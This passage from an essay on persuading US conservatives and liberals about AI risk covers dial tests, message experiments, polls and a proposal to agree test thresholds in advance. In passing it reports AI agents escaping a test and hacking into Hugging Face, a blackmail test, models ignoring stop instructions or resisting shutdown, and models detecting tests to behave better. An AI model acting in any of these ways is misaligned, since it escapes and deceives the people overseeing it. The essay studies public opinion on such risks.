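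The late disclosure matters more for judging safety evidence, and it does not support the usual suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates danger. A company trying to do that would have had good reason to publicise the incidents quickly. If Anthropic held them back, its published failures may understate the real number, and listeners have more reason to doubt its reassurances than its admissions. A company could also exaggerate distant dangers while concealing its own embarrassing incidents. A listener who suspected this would discount Amodei's forecasts but still treat the number of incidents Anthropic admits as a minimum.

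## Messengers, wording and incidents that reach both sides

Conservatives seem to discount warnings about AI from the heads of AI companies, but an account of something AI systems did may persuade them as well as liberals. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from a messaging firm. Researchers have tested wording more often than messengers, and have tested both far more on the public than on politicians.

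### The dial tests of 2026

In July and August 2026 the American consultancy Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people rate a script moment by moment as they listen. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the plan was to start with problems people already worry about, such as jobs and harm to children, then move on to catastrophic risks and finish with proposed rules.

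In the July script, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable effect and says the new script worked with both liberals and conservatives.

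Conservatives who suspect AI companies of seeking favourable rules would give little weight to a warning from those companies' leaders. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* adds that conservatives complain of ideological bias in chatbots. Accepting that the break-in happened required less trust in any one source, because another company could confirm it.

However, the two rounds were not an experiment, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear the warnings or the incident. Its summary also gives no group sizes or scores. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is "dehumanizing" and acknowledging in the August version that AI risk sounds like science fiction. That acknowledgement alone might have won over some sceptics.

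Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning listeners to one of four versions of a script, which would include the leaders' warnings, the incident, both or neither. They would need about 1,600 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and more to compare conservatives with liberals.

Engagious does not say who paid for the tests. Its *Swing Voter Project* (2026) says the firm refines messages for business and advocacy clients, and NPR (2026), its partner in monthly focus groups with swing voters, calls it a messaging firm. In the summary, Engagious looks for the best case for "safety guardrails" and labels the optimistic script the "opposition", so the client probably favoured regulation. To its credit, the firm reported that its own first script had failed with conservatives.

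Participants supported an emergency "kill switch", compulsory incident reports and government testing whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for a kill switch is therefore weak evidence that someone believes AI models resist being switched off. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

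Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that they objected to a one-sided slowdown rather than to the evidence.

### Whether the messenger matters

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes a randomized test with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5.

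| Message | Change when a scientist spoke | Change when a journalist spoke |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message made a large difference and the messenger almost none. Of the many outcomes they measured, the messenger clearly affected only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the messenger did not matter.

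This is a weak test of political coding, though, because neither speaker represented a party. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. The negative message changed opinion on policy much less than belief. It raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, also on a scale from −100 to 100.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned listeners to hear the same AI safety finding from either a Republican or a Democrat. Research on AI messages of any kind is young. The British research group Social Change Lab said in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that virtually no studies existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

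Studies of climate change offer a substitute for direct evidence about AI safety messengers. In *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) attributed corrections to different sources and found that Republicans speaking against their party's usual position were the most persuasive. In *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) tested a month of online advertisements with speakers chosen to appeal to conservatives. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. Because no comparison group saw the same advertisements with liberal speakers, the study cannot show how much of the rise came from the choice of speakers.

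A Republican who warns about climate change is credible partly because listeners expect the opposite. Many Republican voters already worry about AI, so a Republican warning about it would surprise them less. Since September 2026, a Republican who gives that warning has also had to contradict Trump. This makes the warning politically riskier and perhaps more credible, but it also lets opponents call the speaker disloyal.

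People may also be more open to a messenger that seems to have no side. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which everyone read the same argument against their own view, but some were told that people had written it and others that AI had. Participants were more receptive when they thought it came from AI, and in one experiment they also felt less hostile towards the other side. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT lost about a quarter of its influence once people read that it favoured the opposing party. A rival campaign can therefore take away the advantage of seeming neutral.

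### Which words and themes work

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, so they could not rate every message highly.

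Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could distort its result. For example, a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged about zero.

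Extinction also came last in a randomized British trial described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act.

| Theme | American forced choice | British trial (strongest theme = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Relationships | Not tested separately | 38 |
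| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

The British figures are relative scores, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people acted. Social Change Lab also studies climate campaigns and has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which might make a climate sceptic wary of a result that ranks the environment first. But the researchers registered the trial in advance and assigned people at random, which limited their ability to influence the result.

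Both studies measured what moves people to act, not what they believe. A person may accept that AI could cause extinction and still sign a petition about a local data centre, because they can stop the data centre. The low scores for extinction therefore do not show that people reject the evidence for it.

People are also poor at predicting which messages will persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that people asked for gentle, polite climate messages, but urgent ones that told them what to do worked better in a test on 350,000 people. This is a reason to trust the forced-choice ranking less than the British trial, in which over a quarter of participants signed a real petition.

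The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* tested political statements about AI on American voters. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI works against working people and installs "a rich and powerful elite". Voters split almost evenly, 32 per cent to 31, over the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

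Small changes in tone may also help. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used language models to reword news articles and tested the results on 179 Republicans. The rewording made readers more receptive across party lines, but less than the models predicted. Campaigners who ask a chatbot whether a message will persuade conservatives should therefore also test the message on conservatives. Four in five participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so other Republicans might react differently.

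### Arguments and events

An account of an incident can tell people something they did not know. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under half of Americans could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could judge its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. The August dial tests may have worked partly by informing people about such abilities, which would have little to do with party.

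Arguments seem less persuasive to people who have probably heard them before. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read articles about AI safety and generally liked them, but did not clearly change their views. At a public event at Harvard, 89 attendees raised their average estimate of existential risk from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But 93 per cent already agreed before the event that the risk should be a global priority, and the study had no comparison group of people who did not attend.

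Incidents persuade people for bad reasons as well as good ones. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. A story about an agent escaping is equally frightening whether it happens once in 100 tests or once in 10 million. Listeners also need the rate if they are to understand the danger and not only fear it.

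A personal story can also distract people from the policy it is meant to illustrate. The tool in *The As-If Machine* (2026) uses AI to help people write stories about how a distant policy risk would affect them. In one study, on science funding, 13 per cent of the responses about where the exercise failed described people focusing on a personal predicament instead of the policy. A story about an AI agent that deletes one family's photographs could similarly leave readers thinking about backups instead of who tests AI agents.

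### What adapting a message can cost

Calling AI a security risk encourages security remedies. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute found Republicans more supportive than Democrats of export controls on AI (72 to 61 per cent) and of government testing for national security (65 to 56). Democrats were more supportive of coordinating standards with allies (55 to 49). Export controls may keep a model from a rival, but they do nothing to make an American model stop when instructed. Treating AI as a security issue can also shorten debate, leaving less opportunity to raise this limitation.

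The security label may not be necessary. In the same poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats supported mandatory safety testing before release. Support for "safety" testing was higher than for national-security testing by 7 points among Republicans and 16 points among Democrats. The questions differed in other ways, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of the word, but it gives little support to the idea that Republicans will accept tests only if they are called security tests.

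Whether people prefer national or international rules for AI can also depend on the use they have in mind. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people preferred international rules by a modest margin for AI at work and in policing, and by a larger one for military AI. A campaigner who presents loss of control as a military danger might therefore increase support for a treaty more than support for a domestic testing law.

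Messages about jobs have different drawbacks. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that people's preferred responses to AI job losses follow existing party lines. The remedies include retraining and financial help for displaced workers, and a government could provide both without checking whether a model obeys its operators. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so concern about jobs did not easily become a political demand.

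*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that concern about everyday harms could lead to broader rules. A scandal over a chatbot and a teenager, for example, could lead to compulsory audits that also detect models that ignore instructions. But the paper warns that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about such models. It cites Britain's Online Safety Act as an encouraging precedent, since anger over a teenager's death helped to produce a law that ministers have kept extending. Those extensions mostly concern harm to users of online services, however, so they are weak evidence that a child safety law would grow to cover loss of control.

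Attacking AI leaders as a rich elite could discredit the evidence, because much of what the public knows about AI failures comes from AI companies. Listeners who learn to despise the companies' leaders may also stop believing the companies' admissions.

A campaign can also tell each party what it wants to hear. Suppose it tells Republicans that the 8-in-100 result shows the danger of relying on Chinese models, and tells Democrats that it shows the greed of American companies. The test supports neither claim, and anyone who sees both versions will notice that they differ. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a plain message persuades 4 per cent of readers, a tailored one persuades 6 per cent, and readers who discover the other version believe neither. Tailoring then persuades more people only if fewer than one reader in three finds out. This calculation leaves out the damage to the campaign's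 next message.

Stressing different true facts for different audiences is less risky. A campaigner can talk about hospitals to nurses and about weapons to soldiers, as long as the finding applies to both and neither group would feel misled if it heard what the other was told.

### What is known about legislators and officials

Almost all these results concern the public, and politicians may respond differently. The extinction argument did worst in both message tests, yet a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Unlike a short message, a private meeting allows time for questions. But nobody tried a different argument on a comparable group of parliamentarians, and those who agreed to back the campaign may have been worried already.

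*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023. Republicans were significantly less supportive than Democrats of both government regulation of AI and rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". The word "fair" can suggest older disputes about discrimination, so Republicans' answers about those rules may not reflect their views on safety alone.

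Officials may also reach the same position for reasons unrelated to AI risk. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws. Governors have an obvious interest in keeping their states' powers, so little can be inferred from their opposition about what evidence they believe.

The Hugging Face break-in did not bring the parties in Congress together as much as the dial tests might suggest. Only Democrats signed the August letter to OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike focus group participants, legislators who are horrified by an incident also have to consider party leaders, donors and the next election.

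### Agreeing beforehand what would be alarming

People who disagree about AI could decide together, in advance, what test result would worry them, so that they would judge the test before knowing which side it helped. CAISI did part of this when it chose its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's scores, but its critics had no part in the choice.

Supporters of both American parties already share a general standard. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The institute did not ask respondents what evidence would be enough to show control.

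Suppose a Republican adviser who thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated and a campaigner who wants AI to be licensed agree to test whether a model stops when told to. They choose the model, the task, the instructions and a tester they both accept. The tester will do 100 runs and publish the result whatever it is. Both regard a true failure rate of 1 per cent as an ordinary fault and 10 per cent as alarming, so they agree to treat five or more failures as cause for alarm.

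| True failure rate | Chance of five or more failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 98% |

The adviser has already accepted that a model ignoring 8 instructions in 100 is alarming, and the campaigner has accepted that one ignoring 3 is not. The test separates these two rates very well, but for a model that fails 5 per cent of the time, the result is close to a coin toss.

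Agreeing on the instructions in advance matters as much as agreeing on the threshold. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time however the task is worded, a team that tried 200 wordings, with 100 runs of each, would have about an even chance of finding at least one that crossed the threshold. David Sacks made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's blackmail test, and agreeing on the wording beforehand would have answered it.

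The adviser may still expect an alarm to strengthen the case for licences, and so insist on a threshold of 50 failures. The two could reduce this temptation by giving the alarm only a mild consequence, such as a second test by another laboratory, and deciding on the law later. They would also have to keep the exact task from the developer until the test, or the developer could train the model to pass it. Even then, the model might detect the test and behave better than usual.

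Agreeing on a threshold also requires people whom each camp trusts, and the agreement does not bind anyone who didn't take part. A senator who never accepted the threshold can call it arbitrary after seeing the result.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point. The adviser and the campaigner have an easier task because they face a much narrower question, whether one model stops when told to.
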